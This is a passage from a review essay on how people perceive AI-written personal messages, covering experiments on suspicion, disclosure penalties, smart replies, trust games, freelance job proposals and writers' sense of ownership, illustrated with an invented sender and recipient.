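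Sultana and colleagues interpret another result, an average of 1.73, as a weak preference for human work. But the questionnaire's choices ran from "definitely human" to "definitely AI". If the researchers numbered them in that order, 1.73 lies between "definitely human" and "probably human", which is a strong preference. They also conclude that showing the process improves people's opinion of AI-generated work, but they give no ratings of the same work with and without the process shown.

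The survey is therefore evidence of what people say makes effort visible in art. Applying its ranking to apologies would be a stretch. A recipient usually can't watch a video of the sender writing, so the small traces left in the text may matter more to them than to someone looking at a painting.

Polishing removes those traces. Suppose Daniel's draft says "I keep thinking about the tomatoes, which sounds stupid, they're tomatoes, but you'd had them since they were seeds." The sentence is repetitive and rambling. An AI tool asked to improve it might return "I deeply regret the loss of your tomato plants, which I know you had nurtured from seed." This keeps the facts and improves the grammar, but it loses the point where Daniel felt foolish and carried on, which Ruth could have used to judge how he felt. The polished version could have come from a one-line prompt, so if she suspects AI, she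 can't tell that he wrote a draft himself, and he gets no credit for his effort.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that tools could correct imperfections in people's work, but warned that polished content may feel less handcrafted when the system controls more of the result than the user does. They left the right balance to future research. They attribute the loss to the system's choices replacing the user's, but a recipient may object to polish simply because it hides whatever choices the user made.

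Daniel could respond by asking the AI to put back flaws such as a typo, a lower-case "i" and a sentence that trails off. This might work on Ruth once, but if many people did it, flaws would no longer help readers tell who wrote a note. In an invented example, half of all thank-you notes are by AI, and 60 per cent of the notes people write themselves contain a slip, compared with 5 per cent of AI notes. A note with a slip then has a 92 per cent chance of being the sender's own (0.60 ÷ 0.65). If AI users add slips until half of their notes contain one, that chance falls to 55 per cent (0.60 ÷ 1.10), only slightly above the 50 per cent chance for any note.

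Notes without mistakes would also become harder to judge. Such a note has about a 30 per cent chance of being the sender's own under the first set of numbers, and about 44 per cent under the second. People who fake mistakes therefore make faultless writing less suspicious, which helps careful writers. They harm people whose mistakes are real, because readers now have less reason to see those mistakes as a sign of anything except haste. Readers already blame writers for spelling mistakes, so a sender who adds a few on purpose may look careless without looking more sincere.

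## Messages whose AI use is hidden, suspected or discovered

If Daniel asks ChatGPT to write a thank-you note, he probably won't tell Ruth. She may not wonder whether the words are his, and if she does, she will have to judge for herself. Most of the experiments described so far can't show what she would conclude, because the researchers told participants whether AI had been used.

### When nobody mentions AI

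Zhu and Molnar wanted to know what recipients assume when they don't know how a message was written. For the first experiment in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, they recruited 647 American adults in November 2024 for a survey called "Social Perceptions in Interpersonal Communication". They left AI out of the survey's title and instructions so that participants wouldn't start looking for it.

Each participant imagined getting an email of about 230 words from someone called Alex. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four emails, in which Alex was a close friend saying thank you, a stranger applying for work as a nanny, a stranger applying for a job as a data analyst, or a colleague giving feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, and the researchers edited them slightly.

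One group then rated Alex without learning anything more, as people usually do in real life. Everyone else first read a short description of AI chatbots. Some then learned that Alex had written the email "word by word" without a chatbot, some that Alex had generated the whole email with a chatbot and changed nothing, and some that Alex could have done either.

Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, authenticity, thoughtfulness and diligence. Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into one score, where zero is the average for that scenario and one point is roughly a standard deviation.

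| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Participants who knew nothing about the email's origin rated Alex about as highly as those who knew Alex had written it. The difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

Reassuring participants that Roberta herself wrote the note to her friend in hospital raised its ratings, which can make an AI penalty look too big. The same reassurance did not help Alex, presumably because participants already assumed that Alex wrote the email.

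The penalty for known AI use was very large, with a gap of 1.33 points between the human-written and AI-written groups (d = 1.69). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of those in the human-written group were above the AI group's average. When participants described Alex in their own words, negative words were four times as common in the AI group, and positive words about half as common. One participant called Alex "so lazy he used AI". However, the scenario was an extreme case, because Alex hadn't changed a word of the chatbot's text.

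### How much suspicion the ratings imply

The participants who heard that the email could be either gave Alex a score much closer to the human-written group's than to the AI group's. Zhu and Molnar used this to estimate how likely these participants thought it was that a chatbot had written the email. They assumed that an unsure reader mixes the two impressions in proportion to their probabilities:

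uncertain impression = (1 − p) × human impression + p × AI impression

In this formula, p is the probability that a chatbot wrote the email. Solving for p gives:

p = (uncertain − human) ÷ (AI − human) = (0.13 − 0.39) ÷ (−0.94 − 0.39) = −0.26 ÷ −1.33 ≈ 0.195

Zhu and Molnar got 19.4 per cent using unrounded averages. The estimate was 18 per cent for the thank-you email, 24 per cent for the nanny's application and 14 per cent for the data analyst's cover letter. The low figure for the cover letter is surprising, because employers have already begun to discount cover letters because of AI, according to Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*. But presumably few of the participants were recruiters.

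The same formula gives slightly less than zero for the group that knew nothing about the email's origin. Allowing for chance, the data fit a suspicion of up to about 6 per cent.

Real readers may not mix impressions this way. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may think wrongly accusing someone is worse than wrongly believing them. Ruth might privately think there's an even chance that ChatGPT wrote Daniel's note but still give him full credit, because she would feel awful if she were wrong. The formula would then understate her suspicion. It can also give the same result for a group in which everyone is a little suspicious as for one in which a fifth of the people are certain.

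They also suggest that people prefer to believe that others, especially people they care about, write their own messages. On average, participants guessed that 34 per cent of the people close to them had ever used AI to write or edit a message, compared with 42 per cent of Americans in general.

Zhu and Molnar call the impressions in the uncertain group overly positive, and they point out that 46 per cent of participants had used AI for a message in the previous two weeks. But for a recipient, the relevant figure is the share of messages that involve AI, not the share of people who use it. On average, participants had used AI to write or edit messages on 2.25 of the 14 days. If they sent the same number of messages every day and AI wrote all of them on those days, which is surely an exaggeration, the AI share would still be only 16 per cent.

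By that standard, an estimate of 19 per cent isn't naive. A long, polished email is more likely to involve AI than a quick text, so the right figure for Alex's email may be higher. But participants who knew nothing almost never suspected AI, which is better evidence that people don't think about it when they read their email.

### Texts, dating profiles and effort

Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment with 654 other Americans, partly to see whether people had become more suspicious as chatbots became more familiar. The new messages included a social media post about a summer internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and an online dating profile. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the main results were the same.

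This time participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had put in, and how accurately the text reflected the sender's true feelings. Those who knew that AI had written the text gave lower ratings on all three. Those who didn't know whether AI or a person had written it thought the sender had put in as much mental effort as did those who knew that a person had. So if Daniel doesn't tell Ruth he used ChatGPT, she will probably assume he put more thought into the message than he did.

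According to Dolan, lower mental effort and a less accurate reflection of feelings fully explained the penalty. Time isn't part of that explanation, which hints that recipients care more about how much thought a sender puts in than how long the message takes. However, people who imagine a sender thinking hard probably also imagine the sender taking longer.

Like any mediation analysis, this one can't prove that effort was the cause. Someone who says that a message doesn't reflect the sender's feelings has also more or less called it inauthentic, so they would be unlikely to rate the sender as sincere.

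People who often send AI-written messages were no more likely than others to suspect that a message they received was AI-written, though Molnar had expected them to be. They did judge known AI use slightly less harshly, according to the University of Michigan article. Perhaps they think of their own use as an exception, or perhaps they read messages without wondering how the sender wrote them.

Molnar worries that this gives people who use AI secretly an advantage over those who can't or won't use it. The people who gain this advantage may tend to be more educated. In the first experiment, participants with advanced degrees had used AI for messages on about three of the previous 14 days, while those without a college degree had done so on one and a half, even though the two groups used chatbots about equally often overall.

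### The replicant effect

Research on suspicion began before ChatGPT. In three experiments, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) found that people trusted Airbnb hosts less when they thought AI had written the hosts' profiles, but only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. In a mixed set, they mistrusted hosts whose profiles were labeled as AI-written or looked AI-written to them. The researchers called this the replicant effect. Replicants are the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*, who are hard to tell from real ones.

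The mixture of AI-written and self-written profiles matters because travellers compare hosts. A traveller who thinks AI wrote every profile can't use that fact to choose between them, but if some hosts seem to have written their own, the others look worse by comparison. For the same reason, an AI-written apology counts against Daniel more when Ruth thinks most people who are sorry write their own.

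Today's inboxes mix human and AI writing, but the replicant effect may not appear in all of them because it depends on what readers believe. The participants who were told nothing about how Alex's email was written don't seem to have thought of AI at all.

A newer pair of experiments suggests that recipients need little prompting to think of AI use. Cao and Li published them in October 2026 as *The sequential replicant effect in interpersonal sincerity* in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*. *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about AI-written apologies, describes the experiments.

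Both experiments were preregistered, and most participants were Chinese students aged 18 to 24. In one, 546 people took the role of an instructor on an educational platform and read an apology from a student. In the other, 561 people took the role of a teacher and read a letter of thanks. In both, the message came with a clear sign that AI had been involved, an ambiguous sign, or no sign.

Signs of AI use made both the apology and the letter of thanks seem less sincere, and clear signs had a larger effect than ambiguous ones. The partial eta squared was 0.138 for the apology, close to the conventional threshold for a large effect, and 0.089 for the letter, a medium effect. With two groups of equal size, these would correspond to Cohen's d values of about 0.8 and 0.6.

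Participants who first watched a 90-second video about people using AI in everyday conversation were also more suspicious of the message they then read, although it contained no sign of AI. Their suspicion made the message seem less sincere. In the experiment with the letter of thanks, suspicion also made them less willing to return the kindness.

Lee ties the carry-over to the participants who watched the video, so a general reminder that people use AI may have been enough to cause it, without the earlier dubious message that Cao and Li's term suggests. Zhu and Molnar's uncertain group is consistent with this. Those participants had no evidence against Alex, only a description of chatbots and the suggestion that Alex might have used one, but they rated Alex 0.3 points lower than participants who knew nothing.

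The Chinese participants were playing a role, and a teacher reading messages from students may already be thinking about AI. Ruth has much less reason to think of it when she opens a note about her neighbour's cat. Suspicion can also matter outside vignettes. Dolan (2023) reports in *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy between the effects of perceived vs. actual* that people in live chats rate a partner worse if they suspect the partner of using AI-generated replies.

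### Kind words attract more doubt

University of Michigan researchers found that readers doubt AI-written messages more often when the words are kind than when they are hostile (Dunn, 2026, *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*).

This fits the results for John, the friend from the neighbourhood fair. An AI label clearly made him seem less warm only when his message was kind.

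One likely explanation is that people often have reasons to seem kinder than they feel, since politeness requires it and apologies can get them out of trouble, but few have any reason to fake contempt for a neighbour. Ruth can imagine Daniel writing "Thank you, you're a wonderful friend" without meaning it, but it's harder to imagine him writing "You overfed my cat and I'm furious" unless he meant it.

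Another explanation is that people expect chatbots to be polite. A gushing note therefore sounds more like ChatGPT than a rude one does, and readers may feel that a person must be behind the rudeness, even if AI helped with the wording. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants that the sender's chatbot is known for being blunt. If the expectation of politeness is the cause, those participants should start to doubt hostile messages too, whereas the information should make little difference if the cause is motive.

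Under either explanation, growing suspicion would do the most harm to messages people send to be kind. For example, Ruth would doubt a condolence card more readily than an insult.

### Misleading clues

When a message has no label disclosing AI use, a suspicious recipient has to judge from the text, which people do badly. In six experiments published by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman in 2023, 4,600 participants tried to tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones and did little better than chance, according to Copper Sun's *What the research says about trust in AI content* (2026).

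Participants tended to think a person had written a text if it used words like "I" and "my", mentioned family or relationships, or had a colloquial tone. These clues misled them, because they were at least as common in the AI's texts as in those by people. The AI's texts may have these features because it learned from texts by people, who say "I" and mention their families when they write about themselves.

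If Ruth went by the same clues, she would accept a ChatGPT note that began "I was telling my mum about you and Biscuit", and might doubt a stiff, formal note that Daniel had written himself. She would then be wrong both times, whereas tossing a coin would be right about half the time. Her confidence in her own judgment wouldn't help Daniel much either.

These participants knew that they were looking for AI. Someone reading an ordinary message usually isn't, so poor detection alone can't explain why Zhu and Molnar's participants trusted Alex. But poor detection does mean that more suspicion wouldn't automatically lead to better judgment. If readers looked harder and still couldn't tell, they would mostly shift blame from people who used AI to people who sound as if they had.

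Software may detect AI writing better than readers do. In *Sincerity and Artificiality*, Baskin (2026) defends Pangram, an AI detector that literary writers have argued about heatedly, and dismisses objections that it is unreliable or biased against writers from certain parts of the world.

Even if Baskin is right, detection is easier to justify for a story submitted to a magazine than for a private message. A two-line thank-you note also contains very little text for a detector to analyze. Some critics of Pangram object to people using it "without consent", and Daniel might well object too if he learned that Ruth had run his condolences through a detector.

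### Getting caught

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments on AI use at work, with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. People who disclosed their AI use lost other people's trust. Lee reports that those who hid it and were exposed by someone else lost the most.

Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke says people gain some trust by being open but can lose more by admitting they used AI.

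The proofreading result fits poorly with the idea that people penalise AI only when it takes over the thinking, because proofreading leaves the content to the writer. Perhaps participants didn't believe that AI was used only for proofreading, since someone who had used it for everything might say the same. Or the mention of AI alone may have made them wonder about the person's ability.

The results suggest that deception explains only part of the loss of trust, since senders lose trust when they disclose their AI use and lose more when someone else exposes it.

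The results of Glikson and Asscher's experiments on apologies between colleagues seem to conflict with this, because it made no difference whether the person admitted to using AI. But failing to mention something is less damaging than being found out, and participants may not have seen silence as a lie. When a third person reveals the AI use, the fact that they thought it worth reporting can also make it seem more serious.

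The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. PsyPost's *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* describes research in which people preferred open AI use to secret use when they compared the two directly. Real recipients don't make that comparison, because someone like Daniel either tells Ruth he used ChatGPT or doesn't. If he tells her, she may think more about his use of ChatGPT than about his honesty.

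This gives senders a perverse incentive to hide their AI use, which Sahebi and colleagues also noted in their disclosure paradox. In an invented example, Daniel loses 1 point of Ruth's trust if he admits to using ChatGPT, 2.5 points if she hears about it from someone else, and none if she never finds out. On average, he loses less trust by keeping quiet if the chance that she finds out is below 40 per cent (1 ÷ 2.5). If recipients are as unsuspecting as those in Zhu and Molnar's study, the chance is probably far lower than that.

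The risk of discovery builds up over a long friendship, unlike for a job applicant who never hears from the employer again. If Daniel sends Ruth twenty AI-written notes over the years and each has a 3 per cent chance of coming to light, she has a 46 per cent chance of finding out about at least one (1 − 0.97²⁰). She may then go back over the others.

Schilke and Reimann studied trust at work, and the examples in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) are cover letters, grading and advertising campaigns. A client who discovers AI use may worry about quality or feel overcharged. A friend who discovers that an apology came from ChatGPT has a different complaint, and the loss of trust could be greater or smaller than at work.

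### Whether the trust will last

Zhu and Molnar collected their data in late 2024 and mid-2025. Far more people use chatbots now, and email programs offer to write whole messages in the user's own style. Recipients may be less trusting than they were then.

Suspicion did not visibly rise in the seven months between the two experiments, but that is a short time, and the scenarios also changed. To measure a trend, researchers would have to show the same messages to new participants every year.

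People seem more suspicious in other parts of life. In *The rise of AI suspicion*, De Vos (2026) describes how judgment affects the way people encounter news, social media, art and books. Molnar, who began the research partly because he suspected that academics were living in a bubble, says that some university instructors have become overzealous, and that students have sued colleges after failing courses or being expelled over suspected AI use. Instructors have to decide whether students did the work themselves, which is not how people usually read a thank-you note.

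The evidence so far suggests that people, at least Americans, normally trust personal messages, but that a brief reminder about AI can make them suspicious. Nobody yet knows how often people encounter such reminders in ordinary life. Zhu and Molnar point out that people often react differently to things they have experienced than to things they have only read about. Someone might know that ChatGPT can write apologies but not doubt one until she learns that an apology she treasured came from a chatbot. Molnar's team is now testing whether bad experiences like that, or high stakes, make people more watchful.

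More suspicion would also hurt people who don't use AI. Suppose everyone thought there was a 50% chance that a chatbot wrote any unlabelled message. Under Zhu and Molnar's formula, Alex's email would then score −0.28 (0.5 × 0.39 − 0.5 × 0.94), whoever wrote it and however long Alex spent on it. That is about two thirds of a point lower than if readers knew that Alex had written it.

This assumes that people will continue to mind AI as much as they do now, and they may not. Lee notes that participants in Schilke and Reimann's experiments penalised AI use less if they viewed technology favourably, and suggests that the penalty could disappear once AI help is as ordinary as a spellchecker.

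The penalty could also shrink if people came to assume that everyone uses AI. In the original study of the replicant effect, people didn't mistrust Airbnb hosts for using AI when they thought that every host had used it. If Ruth assumed that everyone's thank-you notes came from a chatbot, she might no longer hold it against Daniel that his did, but she would also have little reason to keep his note.

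## Live conversations, trust games and deployed tools

Most of the experiments so far kept the wording fixed, but in real use AI also changes the wording. Daniel's chatbot may write Ruth a warmer note than he would have written himself, and if she doesn't suspect he used AI, she may like him more. To measure that effect, researchers have to let people write to each other.

### Suggested replies in a live chat

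Suggested replies, or smart replies, predate ChatGPT, and by 2017 they made up 12 per cent of the messages people sent through Gmail. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) tested how these replies affect conversations between strangers.

The researchers paired up 438 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each pair had to agree on the three best ways for the site to deal with unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly assigned each person, independently of their partner, to chat with or without Google's smart replies. Participants didn't know whether their partner had smart replies, or which of the messages they received were smart replies.

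The chats lasted about seven minutes and averaged 21 messages. Smart replies made up 14.3 per cent of the messages, and having them available increased the number of messages sent per minute by 10.2 per cent. The researchers left out six pairs who had mostly clicked on suggestions, so the results don't cover conversations that AI wrote almost entirely.

Afterwards, 361 participants completed the survey about their partner. They rated partners who had actually used more smart replies as more cooperative and friendly. But they rated partners they thought had used more smart replies as less cooperative, less friendly and more domineering.

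The result for actual use is harder to interpret because people chose how often to tap a suggestion. Friendly people might tap more often, and their partners might like them simply for being friendly. To avoid this problem, Hohenstein and colleagues relied on the fact that they had randomised who had the suggestions available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with smart replies used them for 20 per cent of their messages, people without them used none, and partners rated the first group 0.4 points higher. Because the groups were assigned at random, the 0.4 points should be due to the suggestions, and each extra 10 per cent of messages written with smart replies would raise the rating by 0.2 points. Economists call this an instrumental variable analysis.

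The method assumes that showing people suggested replies affects their partner's opinion only through the suggestions they send. This would be false if reading "Sounds good!" also made people type friendlier messages of their own. The researchers found no clear sign of that, but their estimates are imprecise. For cooperation, the data are consistent with a benefit anywhere from about a sixth of the reported size to nearly twice that size.

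The benefit probably came from tone. Google's suggestions tended to be cheerful, and people whose partners used more of them wrote more positive messages in return, even when they typed every word themselves.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave each of 291 new pairs either Google's suggestions, only positive suggestions, only negative ones such as "No you are not", or none. Conversations were more negative with the negative suggestions than with Google's (d = 0.32), but they were not clearly more positive with Google's than with none. When the researchers removed the suggested messages from the transcripts, the differences mostly disappeared. Vannoy and colleagues write in their review that the effects survived this removal, which is true of the partners' replies in the first experiment but not of the second experiment.

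### Why suspicion still hurt

Participants were poor judges of who was using smart replies. The correlation between their guesses and the truth was 0.22, so actual use accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in guesses. The two findings are therefore compatible, because someone could tap many suggestions and benefit from the cheerful wording without being suspected, or be suspected despite typing everything.

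Hohenstein and colleagues measured suspicion of AI use rather than assigning it. After the chat, they explained what smart replies were and asked participants how often their partner had used them, from "never" to "always". Assigning suspicion would have meant telling some participants, chosen at random, that their partner was using AI. That would have spoiled the test of actual use, which depended on participants not knowing whether their partner was using it.

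This leaves the cause of the low ratings uncertain. A participant whose partner answered every proposal with "ok" may have found the partner unhelpful and then decided that software had written the replies, or the curt replies may have caused both the dislike and the suspicion. The order of the questions also varied, so some participants read the definition of smart replies before they rated their partner. Reading it could have made them suspicious when they hadn't been during the chat.

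Suspicion probably did some of the harm, as AI labels do, but this experiment can't tell us how much.

The study also provides little evidence about authenticity. The participants were strangers negotiating over a workplace problem, and nobody asked them whether their partner's messages felt sincere or personal.

### Blaming the AI when a conversation fails

In an earlier paper, *AI as a moral crumple zone*, two of the same researchers studied conversations that go badly (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020). They had 113 students chat on their phones with someone the students believed was another student, but who worked for the researchers and followed a script. Some students used WhatsApp, and the others used Google Allo, a now discontinued app that offered smart replies.

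After five minutes of small talk, each pair had ten minutes to rank nine people for the five places in a lifeboat. The partner either accepted the student's choices or prevented agreement by saying things such as "That's terrible" and "I don't get it". The students then divided responsibility for the outcome into shares totalling 100 per cent. The researchers analysed 98 of the conversations, and the table shows the average shares for the 48 that failed.

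| Who was responsible for the failure | WhatsApp | Allo, with smart replies |
|---|---|---|
| The partner | 83.5% | 64.0% |
| The student | 16.5% | 20.1% |
| The AI | Not an option | About 16% |

The figure for the AI is what remains after subtracting the other two shares. Students disagreed a lot about how much to blame the AI. When Hohenstein and Jung left out the highest and lowest fifths of the answers, its average share was only 7.5 per cent, so a minority of students must have blamed it heavily.

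These students blamed the AI even though their partner never sent a smart reply. "Moral crumple zone" originally described a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, but in this experiment the AI took some of the blame for a person.

Some of the shift may be due to the questionnaire, because only Allo users could blame a third party. A fairer comparison would have let WhatsApp users blame the app. The apps also belonged to different companies and differed in more than smart replies.

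The result resembles the prediction that AI softens the impression left by an unkind message, though the ratings of John's blaming message didn't clearly confirm that prediction. But students also trusted their partner more on Allo when the conversation went well. If AI merely made messages weaker evidence about the sender, they should have trusted a pleasant partner less on Allo. Hohenstein and Jung suspect that the cheerful suggestions students saw on their own screens made them more trusting in general.

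### Messages with money at stake

People may say they distrust a sender but still act as if they trust them. Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues tested this with real money in two preregistered experiments with 1,637 Americans (*Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, 2025).

The researchers used the trust game, a standard experiment in economics. Player A starts with ten points, each worth ten cents, and decides how many to send to player B. The researchers then triple whatever A sends, and B decides how much to give back. If A sends six points, B receives 18. A finishes with 13 points if B returns half of them, three more than at the start, but with only four if B keeps everything. A therefore has reason to send points only if B seems likely to share.

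Before A decided, B wrote a short message to win A's trust. Some writers worked alone, while others had a tool based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, that suggested text whenever they paused. They could press a key to accept a suggestion or type over it.

In the first experiment, 602 people played A, and each read one message. Some learned that the writer could use an AI tool, some that the writer could not, and the rest only that the writer might have used one. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many points they sent or how much they said they trusted the writer. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two explanations fit the data, favoured "no effect" over an effect by 37 to one for stated trust but only four to one for points.

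In the second experiment, 493 people in the role of A each read eight messages, half of them written with the AI tool. The researchers told some players about the AI on every message and told the others nothing. Players sent slightly fewer points in response to messages written with AI (eta squared of 0.01). Disclosure made no detectable difference to this effect, so the players were probably reacting more to the wording than to being told that AI was involved.

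The AI-assisted messages were longer, and software that scores texts by the kinds of words they contain rated them warmer in tone but slightly less authentic. The authenticity score reflects only word choice, and nobody asked readers whether the messages felt authentic. The AI-assisted messages also contained fewer references to numbers, which might help explain the small loss of points. A player about to risk money may find "I'll send you back 15" more persuasive than friendly sentences about teamwork.

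Messages also tended to earn fewer points when the AI had written a larger share of the words. But most writers used the tool for either very little or nearly all of the message, so the experiments provide little evidence about moderate use.

The "efficiency" in the paper's title is trust earned per minute of writing. Writers with the AI tool did better on this measure because they finished sooner and earned about as much trust as those without it. In the first experiment, the advantage was clear only when readers weren't told about the AI. In the second, it held either way.

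### Trusting someone and feeling addressed

People who knew about the AI mostly sent the money anyway, but that doesn't show that the messages felt personal to them. Player A only has to predict what a stranger will do with some points. Ruth might treasure a note from a cousin she would never trust with money, and she might happily lend Daniel £50 but still feel that his thank-you note wasn't really meant for her.

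Purcell and colleagues similarly distinguish cognitive trust, which rests on reasons to think that someone is reliable, from affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond. Their experiments concern cognitive trust, and they warn that AI could still damage affective trust, especially in close relationships.

The messages in these games could not have been personal anyway. In the first experiment, 94 writers supplied messages for 602 readers, so each message went to about six people on average, and the writer knew nothing about them.

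The game also differs from an apology in how much a message can show about its sender. Every player B has a reason to sound trustworthy, and a dishonest one can type "I promise to share" as quickly as an honest one. By the logic of costly signalling, such a promise is weak evidence even without AI, so AI can do little to weaken it further.

But money isn't the whole explanation. Players also rated how benevolent the writer seemed, which is close to warmth, and AI made no meaningful difference to that either. This is hard to reconcile with the large drop in warmth for John's apology. Purcell and colleagues suggest that people may see an AI tool as legitimate when the system provides it, which could explain the difference. Accepting a suggestion built into the game reveals little about the writer, whereas John presumably decided for himself to get help apologizing to a friend.

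### Group discussions with AI tools

*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) studied continuing conversations in which the whole group had AI tools, whereas a trust game ends after one message. The researchers put 680 Americans into groups of five on a site that resembled Reddit. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three topics: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income.

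Some groups had no AI, and each of the others had one of four tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o: a chat assistant, ideas for starting a conversation, feedback on draft comments, or three suggested replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. Afterwards, participants rated the discussion and the replies to their own comments, and said which members of their group they thought had used AI.

| AI tool | Participants who used it at least once | Others believed to use AI | Quality of comments, compared with no AI | Ratings of replies received, compared with no AI |
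|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.8% | – | – |
| Chat assistant | 94.4% | 38.9% | Lower | Lower |
| Conversation starters | 71.7% | 37.7% | Lower | Lower |
| Feedback on drafts | 74.8% | 39.1% | No clear difference | Lower |
| Suggested replies | 64.3% | 43.6% | No clear difference | Slightly higher, but weak evidence |

All four tools led people to write longer comments. With the chat assistant, the average length rose from about 19 words to 29. People who had the chat assistant or suggested replies also became more likely to say that AI would encourage them to join online discussions. Conversation starters spread participation more evenly within groups.

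Readers were less pleased. Every tool increased the number of "dislike" reactions, and none improved the rated quality of the discussion. Recipients responded best to suggested replies, as they had in Hohenstein and colleagues' chats, and these replies also attracted more "love" reactions. This may be because people like agreement. When participants picked a suggestion, they chose an agreeing one 49 per cent of the time and a disagreeing one 21 per cent of the time.

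In the groups without AI, participants thought that about one in seven of the others had used it. The rules banned outside tools, so those suspicions were wrong unless people cheated. In the groups with AI, participants suspected about two in five of the others, although between 64 and 94 per cent had used the tool at least once.

They may not have missed most of the AI's text, though. With the chat assistant, only 13 to 16 per cent of comments directly overlapped with what the AI had written. People mostly used it to chat about the topic or check facts, then wrote their own comments. The discussion still seemed worse to readers, perhaps because the comments had become wordier.

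Møller and colleagues also conclude that AI made the discussions feel less authentic, but their evidence is weaker. Their questionnaire had no question about authenticity, so the conclusion relies on optional written feedback from 245 participants, 34 of whom called the AI's responses too generic. The participants were partly reviewing a tool they had used themselves, so their comments are only indirect evidence of how messages felt to recipients.

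The quality ratings are better evidence, but they are less certain than a sample of 680 suggests. The participants were in only 136 groups, and one tedious member can lower the other four people's opinion of a discussion.

### Job applications that lost their value

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined real hiring for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. By 2024, it helped only as much as a cut of about $15. Tailoring used to signal effort, because workers who spent longer on a proposal usually produced a more tailored one. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored on average. Tailoring also stopped predicting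 whether the person hired would finish the job with a five-star rating. The paper's simulation suggests that if written proposals carried no information at all, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the link between tailored letters and employers' replies on the same site weakened by 52 per cent after the AI tool launched. It weakened by 36 per cent even for letters written without that tool, though some of those workers may have used ChatGPT. Employers couldn't see who had used AI, so they relied less on everyone's letters and more on workers' past records. Some effort still seemed to help, since workers who spent longer editing an AI draft were more likely to get the job. An employer on the site received about 50 applications for a typical job, enough to notice that the letters had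 all become more tailored. Ruth gets one thank-you note at a time, so she may not suspect AI, just as Zhu and Molnar's readers didn't.

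## Studies of senders: control, ownership and the feeling that the words are one's own

Researchers who study writers can vary control more directly than those who study recipients, by giving people tools that take over different parts of the writing. However, the writers usually rate the results themselves, so these studies can show whether a writer feels that a message is their own but not whether the recipient would agree.

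Psychological ownership is a writer's feeling that a text is their own. *Rewriting the Self* traces it to how much of themselves people put into something, how much control they have over it, and how familiar it is to them. People can put their name on a text without feeling that it is theirs.

### Early studies

People will sign a text that doesn't feel like theirs. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 people, in which GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, produced personalised text such as postcards. Participants didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of the text, but often didn't credit the AI either. The more influence they had over the text, the more they felt it was theirs.

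The second study compared the AI with a supposedly human ghostwriter. Participants were more likely to say the text belonged to the ghostwriter when they thought the ghostwriter was a person. Senders may therefore feel less ownership when a person helps them than when an AI does. Roberta might feel that a note written by the florist was less her own than one written by ChatGPT, although the people who judged her thought both were about equally inauthentic.

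In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2023), 738 American adults wrote an email asking their manager for a promotion. Some wrote alone. For the others, GPT-4 suggested how to continue whenever they paused, in either a self-assured or a hesitant style. About 61 per cent of those who got hesitant suggestions felt a lot or a great deal of control over the writing process, compared with just under half of those who got self-assured ones.

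The bolder style may have pushed people to sound unlike themselves. But they also used it more. The AI wrote 55 per cent of their text on average with the bolder style and 45 per cent with the hesitant one, and the extra AI text could explain the difference. The researchers didn't ask the people who wrote alone about control, so the experiment can't show how much either kind of suggestion reduced people's sense of control.

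In *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 19 professional writers tried two versions of a GPT-4 writing tool, one of them adapted to their own style. In interviews, they connected authenticity mainly with the experience of writing and what they brought to it from their own lives, so a text could match their style perfectly and still lack some authenticity for them.

### Gratitude letters with an AI assistant

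Bui, Salavath and colleagues' *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) is the experiment closest to Daniel's situation. About half of its 401 participants wrote a letter to someone who had done something kind for them, and the others wrote a private reflection on what they were grateful for. Everyone wrote for at least 15 minutes with an assistant called Ami, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two versions of Ami. One asked questions, such as "How has your friendship influenced or enhanced your experience with your hobby?", and never added text to the document. The other suggested how to continue a sentence when the writer paused for about a second, and the writer could press a key to accept. The researchers instructed this version to copy the writer's vocabulary and avoid gushing words such as "truly" and "deeply". Writers could also ask it for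 advice on what to add.

| What writers rated | Result | Partial eta squared for the kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, on a slider from "AI" to "Me" | Higher with questions | 0.020 |
| Ownership, on a questionnaire | No clear difference | 0.002 |
| Control, on a slider | No clear difference | 0.007 |
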